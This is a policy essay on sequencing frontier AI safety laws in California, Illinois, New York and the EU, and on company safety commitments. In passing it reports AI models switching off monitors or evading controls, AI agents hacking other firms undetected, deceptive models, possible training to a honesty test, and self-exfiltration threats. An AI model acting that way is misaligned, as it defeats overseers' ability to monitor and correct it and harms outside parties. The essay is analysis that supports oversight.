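| European Union, AI Act | Test models, reduce severe risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | European AI Office | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
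| United States, federal framework | Nothing; developers may offer models for review before release | Federal government | June 2026 |

California's SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework, but the developer can be fined for breaking it. Large developers must also give staff who manage risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. According to Kodama and Chen, anyone who uses it must get monthly updates on the investigation. If the engineer with the suspicious log reported it this way, she would get replies, unlike when she filed her risk form.

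SB 53 doesn't require an outside check, but California began preparing for one in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that verify AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors starting January 1, 2029. Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. Nine days after signing them, Governor Gavin Newsom brought some of the work forward with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gives officials until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verifiers and until December 1, 2027 to complete the groundwork for the registry.

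The order also told officials to study four possible changes to state law by November 16:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs
- having them check the frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more losses of control

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

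Newsom released the resulting recommendations on November 18, and they go further than the questions did. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who co-authored the simulations of silly rules, was one of the four outside advisers.

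These are still proposals. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Four lawmakers have already drafted bills, and Newsom plans another order so that agencies can start preparing before any of them pass, as KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reported on December 2.

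New York gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit, and its duties take effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must start filing disclosures with the state and protecting whistleblowers in 2027, a year before they need a framework or an auditor. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

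The European Union's AI Act allows far larger fines. Makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, which includes using independent evaluators for new frontier models. Amendments known as the digital omnibus have postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

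The US federal government has no comparable law. Its June 2026 framework is the voluntary review scheme that Gizmodo called safety theater. Developers may still see some risk in declining to take part. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in the same month the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The administration also wants Congress to override state AI laws. A developer that expects Congress to do so has less reason to hire staff to comply with those laws, so it may gain less capacity from an early rule than an oil refinery gained from decades of pollution law.

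### Start with disclosure

Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for starting with disclosure in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that hasty rules may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives officials some means to verify it. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step. They want California to build up outside evaluation next, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

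The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. It also has some support on the right. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Disclosure is the starting point most likely to look pointless, because an engineer may never learn whether anyone used the summaries she wrote. Any resulting carelessness could spread fairly easily to later duties. Those that Ziosi and colleagues have in mind, such as fuller incident reports, would again require staff to write an honest account, probably for the same officials. In the dice experiments, dishonesty spread most readily between tasks of that kind. The carelessness may also persist, because early disclosure duties usually stay in force when new ones arrive.

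On the other hand, disclosure builds the most capacity for its cost, both in companies and in the agency that handles their filings. Whether this outweighs the loss depends heavily on verification, which lags behind disclosure in California. Developers have had to publish frameworks since January 2026, but the state doesn't have to publish criteria for verifiers until May 2027, and nobody has to hire one yet. So for at least 16 months, companies will be learning how California treats safety frameworks when it has few independent ways to check them.

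### Start with a few binding duties

Anthropic once favored a gradual start. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the company's 2024 view that prototyping a testing regime was the way to learn what standards AI needs. By June 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, was asking for mandatory outside testing in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He modeled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe planes.

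Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require each covered developer, within six months of a law's enactment, to work with an evaluator that had no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether the company had assessed its risks properly.

This plan seems unlikely to set off the early steps by which theater is said to weaken compliance. Four tests are too few to become clutter, and engineers need little persuading that a model shouldn't help anybody make a pathogen. The managers surveyed by Rorie and colleagues were less willing to break rules when they thought doing so would endanger lives. Outside testers also make compliance less dependent on staff goodwill.

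The tests have to measure the real danger, though. Suppose a mandatory biology test checked whether a model could answer textbook questions, when the danger was that it could fix a novice's mistakes in a laboratory. Engineers would notice immediately, and they would then wait weeks for permission to release a model because of a test they knew was useless. That would be a much more burdensome form of theater than a disclosure form. Aviation regulators had decades of crash investigations to learn from, but an AI regulator that started with the power to block a release would have little practice. The first company it blocked could lose a great deal of money and would probably sue.

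California's recommendations would be compulsory, like Amodei's plan, but much broader, covering all AI developers and every stage from training to deployment. This makes it more likely that some company will have to do paperwork about a danger its models can't pose.

### Wait for useful rules

Some critics would delay obligations until someone can write rules that work. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor bills because national and international AI standards were still developing. R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* argues that regulation needs a solid analytical foundation first, and that Newsom should follow the standard he set when he vetoed SB 1047, that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". At the end of September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*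 (2026), executives of leading AI companies endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation. But OpenAI supported both auditor bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

Nobody can feel contempt for a rule that doesn't exist, so waiting to issue one avoids the first four steps almost entirely, except where companies write pointless forms of their own. It also makes sense to wait for guidance, which New York City's employers lacked. The Illinois legislature has given developers until 2028 to find an auditor.

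But waiting for evidence only helps if someone is collecting it. AI companies hold much of the information a regulator would need, such as how often models evade their developers' controls. A government that refuses to require disclosure until it has better evidence may wait a long time. An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an international scientific report's warning that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI capabilities suddenly jumped. Waiting also gives up the practice and staff that early rules provide. And companies can still comply only symbolically with a late rule, as happened with the Civil Rights Act.

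The research on compliance therefore gives only weak support for delaying rules in general. A pointless early rule would probably lower later compliance by a few percentage points, and a rule that people can see in use may not lower it at all. The research gives better support for delaying particular requirements, such as a release test that no one yet knows how to design. In the meantime, governments can require disclosure where officials are ready to use it and binding tests where good ones exist.

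### Do weak laws get in the way of strong ones?

The order in which rules are introduced also affects whether the serious rule passes at all. The claim about compliance doesn't cover this political harm, but legislators have to consider both harms.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found evidence of such harm in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). Across six experiments, they asked people about policies to reduce carbon emissions. Some could support only a carbon tax, while others could also support a "nudge" that would enroll households in green electricity unless they opted out. The nudge would achieve much less than the tax, but its availability reduced support for the tax, even among people involved in making policy. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem cheaply.

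Newsom expressed a similar fear about AI when he vetoed SB 1047. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because small models it didn't cover might be just as dangerous. If voters hear that California has the strongest AI law in the country, some may conclude that the problem is solved.

The researchers also found that when they told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people liked the nudge just as much. Sponsors of a disclosure law could therefore say that it will not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. But they have an incentive not to, since few politicians announce a law by listing its limits. It's also uncertain how far the findings apply to laws already in force, because participants chose between written proposals and had no time to see a weak policy fail or get used to it.

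Climate policies have often grown stricter. In 2002, California required its utilities to get 20% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. Legislators raised the target several times, and in 2018 they set it at 60% by 2030. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner argue in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017) that the order in which governments introduce climate policies can help them become stricter. California and the European Union mostly introduced subsidies and renewable energy targets before carbon prices. The earlier policies made clean technology cheaper and created companies that profited from it, which then supported stricter policies. Meckling and colleagues also warn that such companies can become attached to wasteful subsidies.

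The European carbon market is an even closer parallel to a weak AI law. When it opened in 2005, governments gave out more emission permits than companies needed, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. At that price, companies had hardly any reason to pollute less. But the market's procedures were strict from the start. Companies had to measure their emissions, have the figures independently verified, and pay €40 for every ton they emitted without a permit. Governments later reduced the supply of permits, and in 2023 the price briefly passed €100. The market still worked after the early price collapse, perhaps because companies had learned that the authorities would count every ton.

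These are success stories. People who study how policies become stricter choose places where that happened, so policies that stayed weak get less attention. Gradual tightening can also provoke the backlash it is supposed to avoid. France raised its carbon tax from €7 a ton in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, then abandoned further increases after the yellow vest protests.

AI laws have so far followed the pattern of California's electricity targets more than that of the nudge. CSIS records that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before passing them, but Illinois adopted it in 2026. As of June, the kill switch had also disappeared from every new state bill that CSIS examined, but by November California's recommendations included a stronger version. So passing a modest law did not stop California from considering a strict one a year later.

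However, we can't give SB 53 much of the credit. In his September order, Newsom cited recent events as the reason, including AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Incidents like these might have led to the same recommendations even if California had passed nothing in 2025. The state may have responded faster because it already had legal definitions to build on and an agency that took incident reports, but nobody has compared it with a state that had neither.

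### A break-even example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a serious rule would prevent 100 units of harm if every company fully complied, and an early rule prevents only one unit. Each percentage point of lost compliance with the serious rule then costs one unit. If *d* is the number of points lost because of the early rule, and *g* is the number gained because companies have better staff and procedures, the early rule's net benefit is:

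1 − *d* + *g*

If we leave out any gain in capacity, the early rule does net harm when it lowers later compliance by more than one percentage point. The next table uses the rough estimates from earlier sections.

| Effect of the early rule on later compliance | Net benefit in units |
|---|---|
| None | +1 |
| Falls by 1 point | 0 |
| Falls by 2 points, as estimated for a dissimilar duty | −1 |
| Falls by 6 points, as estimated for a similar duty | −5 |
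| Rises by 7 points, because better procedures outweigh lost respect | +8 |

A one-point change is far too small for any study so far to detect. The value of an early rule that does almost nothing by itself therefore depends on side effects that nobody can currently measure. An early rule that prevented ten units would be much safer, because it would have to lower later compliance by more than ten points to do net harm, and none of the estimates is that large. Legislators don't need to know the exact size of the spillover if they choose early rules that are useful in their own right.

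The political effects can easily be as important. Suppose that without an early rule, the serious rule has a 50% chance of passing and companies would comply 80% of the time. The expected benefit is:

0.50 × 0.80 × 100 = 40 units

Suppose the early rule prevents its one unit but lowers later compliance to 74%. If the chance of passage stays at 50%, the total falls to 38. If the early rule raises that chance to about 53%, as the climate record suggests it could, the total returns to 40. If people treat the early rule as a substitute and the chance falls to 45%, as the nudge experiments suggest, the total is about 34.

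### Five tests for an obligation

An obligation is less likely to become theater, or to look like it, if legislators can answer five questions before it takes effect:

1. Which decision could the result change, and who makes that decision?
2. Have the people who must do the work heard a convincing reason for it?
3. Who will read what they produce, and will that person reply?
4. What happens to a company that ignores the duty?
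5. When will somebody review it, and can they repeal it?

A June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have required a state commission to name the law that each audit standard served, publish the date the standard was last revised, and review the standard at least once a year.

### Incident reporting

If a developer reports that a model has learned to switch off monitors and the state passes on the warning, another developer could search its own logs the same afternoon. Such a warning would be useful because it could change a decision, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee that the state will share it. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, directs the emergency office to report to the Legislature and the governor, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. These reports may help legislators, but they won't reach an engineer in time. The office also has no power to order a shutdown,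 one of the gaps that the November recommendations would fill.

The definition of an incident affects whether the duty to report seems reasonable. SB 53 sensibly exempts deceptive behavior in tests designed to provoke it, since reports on every such test would overwhelm the emergency office. But the governor's order asked officials to study extending the definition to the kinds of loss of control that large developers had recently reported. If the current law misses such cases, the engineer may have to report her ambiguous log while another team has no clear duty to report a model that broke into someone else's network, which would give her little reason to respect the lawmakers.

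Someone competent also has to read the reports. Ziosi and colleagues treat sorting incident reports as one of the design choices that California must get right at the start. One member of their writing group now works at the emergency office, so the office has at least one specialist. A simple improvement would be for the office to reply to every report within a week, even if only to name the official who read it and say what she intends to do.

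Duplicate requirements could undermine incident reporting faster than anything else. One serious incident might require a report to New York within 72 hours, others to California and Illinois within 15 days, and another to the European AI Office in as little as two days. Army officers didn't report contact with the enemy because they dreaded making the slides. States could avoid tempting companies to skip reports in the same way by accepting one short common form at first and asking for details later. Europe's code already stages its reports, with a final one due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. SB 53 allows California to recognize federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own, and Illinois's law also provides for compatibility with some other regimes, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

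Enforcement is the weakest point because a regulator can't fine a company for hiding an incident the regulator never hears about. Whistleblower protections help, and CSIS considers their removal from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity. The twice-yearly test message suggested earlier would at least show that the state notices when it doesn't hear from a company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that California's technology department may advise legislators on which developers the law should cover. It would be useful for an agency to review the list of reportable incidents and advise legislators on that too.

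### Published frameworks

A safety framework changes a decision only if it commits the company to something. "If a model can plan an attack on a power grid without help, we will not release it until two outside teams have failed to get past its safeguards" could delay a launch in a way that "We take cyber risk seriously" could not. A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to prefer vague statements, a problem that also affects voluntary commitments.

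Publishing a safety framework hasn't by itself ensured that companies test their models. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism. The index was based on what companies disclosed, so some may have tested more than they reported. Even so, a framework can look complete to the public when the company's engineers have never run the tests.

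Those engineers are the best judges of whether a framework is real. If they learn of a promise only when the legal department publishes it, they will probably see it as public relations. A company could ask the people who run the tests to write the relevant pages and to name the result that would stop a release. A regulator could then ask each year for an example of a decision that the framework changed, which would be hard to fake. A developer that could not produce one in three years would have a useless framework, an unusually safe set of models, or managers who ignored the warnings, any of which would be worth investigating.

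Coverage could also become a problem, as it did with the hiring law. SB 53's duties depend on how much computing power a developer has used, which companies rarely publish. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI could identify only three models above California's threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI. Outsiders who see no framework on a smaller company's website may be unable to tell whether it has broken the law. Illinois will handle this better because large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, which should give the state a list of the companies it regulates.

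### Outside audits

Audits can check whether a company's account of itself is true, which disclosure can't do. They are also the easiest of these duties to turn into expensive theater. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books, and cites as a warning Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts and collapsed along with its client. Like Andersen, an AI auditor will depend on the company it audits for its fee. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a motive to be lenient.

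Illinois could do more to ensure that someone reads developers' safety reports. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from Crowell & Moring, explains that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days and give the full report to the emergency agency and the attorney general if they ask for it. If neither asks, the most informative document the law produces may never be read outside the company. The law could fix this at very little cost by requiring developers to send every full report to the state automatically and an official to answer its main findings in writing.

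A yearly audit may also come too late to affect a release. It can reveal that a company skipped its own tests in March, which should make the next release safer, but people will have been using the March model since then. Yearly audits are therefore suitable for checking procedures, such as whether staff investigate suspicious logs, but they can't replace the pre-release tests needed for the four dangers on Amodei's list.

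Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of either exist for frontier AI. The Transparency Coalition regards the voluntary framework that the US standards agency issued in 2023 as the only generally recognized one for AI risk. The critics who would wait have a point here. If California publishes good criteria in May 2027, Illinois auditors will have about eight months to learn from them before their duty begins. If California is late or its criteria are vague, Illinois would do better to begin with trial audits, fining developers that refuse to take part but not those that get poor results. After a year of trials, auditors would know which questions help them find problems and which only generate documents.

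### An order that follows from the tests

Incident reporting should come first, because the state can use reports immediately and needs practice handling them. It should start with a short form, a named official who reads the reports, and a guaranteed reply. Binding tests for the most serious dangers should come next, each introduced as soon as evaluators can show that it distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Tests for cybersecurity risks might be ready before tests for loss of control, and should not be delayed until both are ready. Safety frameworks can be required early if they name the results that would stop a release. Routine audits should begin only after auditors have standards to apply and officials have time to read the findings.

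Adding a new duty is also a chance to remove an old one. By 2028, an auditor in Illinois may be examining the same safeguards that the developer describes in its framework, transparency reports and risk summaries. The state should find out which of these documents the auditor and state officials used during the trial year, and drop the others before the audit becomes compulsory. Engineers would then see the government drop paperwork it didn't need just before the new rule took effect, which would give them some reason to believe that it needs the rest.

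## How AI companies can keep voluntary commitments meaningful

Staff at a frontier developer work under both legal duties and the company's own promises, some of which go beyond any law. Legislators can repeal the duties they wrote, but not those promises. If a company has promised to investigate every sign of deception and an engineer there knows that nobody does, the company itself has created the theater.

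Critics make two claims about voluntary commitments. The first is that poor regulation leads companies to drop commitments they would otherwise have kept. Testing this requires a record of what companies changed, when and why. The second is that employees who watch their company ignore a hollow commitment take its serious ones less seriously. Testing this requires evidence of how staff behave after managers break their word, which is much scarcer.

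### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

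A company with a zero may still be protecting its weights and have good reasons not to describe its defenses. But outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping its promise in secret or has forgotten it, and most of its employees probably can't either.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below the limits they had set. The promise to publish was easy to check, and most leading developers kept it. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that was mostly placeholders, and its fuller version came six months late, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies.

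Reports on individual models have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it didn't consider the model a frontier one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report in August. Google argued that the promise didn't apply yet, and OpenAI argued that it didn't apply to this model, but neither disputed that safety reports were worthwhile.

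### Four companies and their own rules

The same kind of argument recurs in disputes about the frameworks themselves.

| Developer | Promise | What the company did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misaligned behavior once a model reaches "High" cybersecurity capability | Released its first such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026 without clearly meeting that standard | The wording was ambiguous and covered only models that could also act alone for long periods |
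| Google DeepMind | Run new evaluations when an update greatly improves performance | Updated Deep Think in February 2026, published no new evaluations at the time | Evaluations of the older model applied, and further unpublished tests had found the update safe |
| xAI | Don't deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Released a coding model that scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The rule didn't apply to a coding model |
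| Anthropic | Pause development if safeguards fall behind a model's capabilities | Withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Thresholds were ambiguous, politics had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest standards alone |

Competition or cost most likely explains Google's conduct. Its updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, so it was reasonable to ask for a new evaluation. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this newer model, though Google said otherwise. Either way, Google could apparently have published new results by waiting a few days.

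OpenAI's case involves a badly designed promise as well as commercial pressure. The company admitted that it had no robust way to measure whether a model could act alone for long periods. As it read the promise, the safeguards therefore depended on an ability it might never detect. In April 2025, OpenAI had already revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any such move.

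xAI's rule was only a week old when the company made an exception to it, so a change in the market or the law is an unlikely explanation. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. The rule may have led xAI to make the model more honest, or xAI may have trained it to do well on that one test. The score alone can't show which.

Anthropic's withdrawal is the best documented. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the original policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, with a commitment to pause if the company couldn't keep up. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said that the old one had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

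But the thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are already available. The most demanding security standard requires protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report cited by Anthropic called "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

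Competition also mattered. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in. Still, staff have a reason not to look very hard for dangers if their company's promises penalize it for finding them.

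Companies sometimes accept commercial costs for safety. *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, after one of its agents had hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training after a series of incidents. But both slowdowns followed incidents, and a threshold is meant to make a company act before one happens.

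None of the four companies blamed a pointless rule for its decision, even though regulation makes a more respectable excuse than competition. Anthropic instead complained that governments had done too little to bind its rivals. So the record gives almost no support to the idea that poor regulation drives companies to abandon their promises. It fits better with the view that companies drop or reinterpret promises when keeping them becomes expensive.

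### SB 53 and the wording of promises

SB 53's penalties for breaking a published framework could still affect how companies write their promises. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has similarly complained that the compliance framework contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally.

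According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replied to Calvin by defending both the compliance document and the new voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

This is the clearest evidence that legal penalties encourage vague promises, since Anthropic wrote the document for the law, but it comes from one company. Anthropic's detailed policy had no comparable legal force before SB 53, so California residents didn't lose a binding promise. Afterwards, the company could be fined over the vague document but could change the detailed policy at will. It weakened the detailed policy two months later, though none of the reasons it gave concerned the law's penalties.

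There is less evidence that SB 53 has made promises more credible. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. A year earlier, a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework would not have had that legal consequence. The law also requires a large developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change to its framework, which makes it harder to weaken one quietly. It penalizes materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, even outside the framework, so claiming safeguards it doesn't use is a legal risk for a company. Nobody seems to have documented a developer delaying a release because of these provisions.

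The size of the fine may help explain this. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue early in 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. Such a fine is unlikely to make executives delay a valuable model, though it gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

Raising the fine would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to word them vaguely. Setting minimum contents would help prevent that vagueness. Under Europe's code of practice, as Kodama and Chen explain, a developer chooses its own security goal, but however brief its framework is, the goal must at least cover non-state attackers and insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out. California could do something similar, since Ziosi and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks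 as something the state still has to decide.

### When managers break their word

A survey of 54 nursing teams by Hannes Leroy and colleagues, *Behavioral Integrity for Safety, Priority of Safety, Psychological Safety, and Patient Safety* (2012), offers some evidence about how broken promises affect hospital staff. When a head nurse's actions matched her words about safety, her team gave safety a higher priority and felt more able to admit mistakes. Teams reported fewer treatment errors to the head nurse when they gave safety a higher priority, but more when they felt able to speak up.

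If the same happens at an AI company, a manager who ignores a published promise could make engineers more careless and less willing to report problems. There would then be more problems, but staff would report a smaller share of them, so the number of reports might stay the same and a company that only counted reports would not notice the change.

The nursing study is a survey, so it can't show that the head nurse's conduct caused the difference. Nurses who like their manager may rate everything about the team more favorably. But the study does measure something close to the claim, which no one has done at a frontier developer.

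A hollow promise could weaken a company's later compliance without making its staff careless about safety, because the people who took the promise most seriously are the most likely to resign over it. In the best-known case at an AI company, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He left for Anthropic, and several colleagues left OpenAI around the same time.

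Employees who stay may keep raising concerns for some time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people who gave those warnings clearly hadn't learned to ignore safety, but it would be more useful to know whether they would give such warnings again. A company could find out by asking people who had raised a concern what happened next and whether they would raise another.

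### Self-regulation in older industries

After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that its members had to adopt. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and other companies from 1987 to 1996 in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members improved no faster than nonmembers and seem to have improved more slowly. At that time, the program had no outside verification and no real penalty for members that ignored it.

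Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that joining the program raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants. But in a companion paper, they found that the program cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds.

The difference may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies are likely to keep promises to protect their weights, which are worth billions of dollars to them, more reliably than promises to delay a release. We can't test this prediction with the White House scores because they measure what companies disclosed about their security, not how good it was.

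Government inspections can make voluntary promises more reliable. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some plants had reported their own violations to the government and promised to police themselves. They were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment, which fits the idea that threats crowd out a company's own motivation. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep their word.

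These results suggest that voluntary commitments work best when they supplement inspection. The results also give outsiders a reason to trust a company's new promises less if it has interpreted its old ones loosely.

Promises can also reduce demand for inspection. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

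The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes close to those conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page agreement in September 2026. Basu describes it as deliberately light and says it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only a start. The agreement didn't deter California from issuing much stricter recommendations seven weeks later. Its effect on Congress is harder to judge, because federal legislation was already making little progress.

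A company's sincere promise may reassure legislators enough that they never pass a law holding its competitors to the same standard, and competition may then force the company to break the promise. Anthropic's new policy partly addresses this problem by listing what the company will do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry must do. Readers can compare the two lists to see how far the voluntary commitments fall short.

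### Promises that change decisions

A company should make few promises and tie each to a specific decision. For example, it could promise that any log in which a model appears to disable a monitor will go to a named reviewer within two days, and that the model will lose access to internal systems until the reviewer clears it. An engineer who found such a log would know what to do with it and could see whether the company followed through.

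Some of the goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap are more meaningful than others. One is to "launch" ambitious security research projects, which the company could do without changing any decision. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. Someone could test that by planting a suspicious record and checking whether the search finds it.

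As with a published framework, the engineers who will carry out a promise should help write it and be told the reason for it. They are the most likely to know that a test doesn't exist yet or that a deadline is impossible. Before any safeguard depended on measuring long-range autonomy, OpenAI's engineers could presumably have pointed out that nobody knew how to measure it. Consultation also lets the company record what everyone understood the wording to mean, which makes it harder for managers to claim later that it was ambiguous.

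Every threshold also needs a rule for inconclusive test results. A company might treat a threshold as crossed when its tests can't rule that out, as Anthropic did when it introduced stronger biological safeguards in May 2025. This is a manageable burden when the safeguard is a filter but a very heavy one when it is a pause. For the more burdensome safeguards, a company could name an outside evaluator in advance to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Otherwise, the people with the most to lose from a positive result will interpret the evidence.

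### Outside checks

Evaluators such as METR can check whether a company's evidence supports its safety claims. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the next report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

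Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but did neither, so the review was more than theater. However, the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal report, so they had little chance of finding any problem it omitted.

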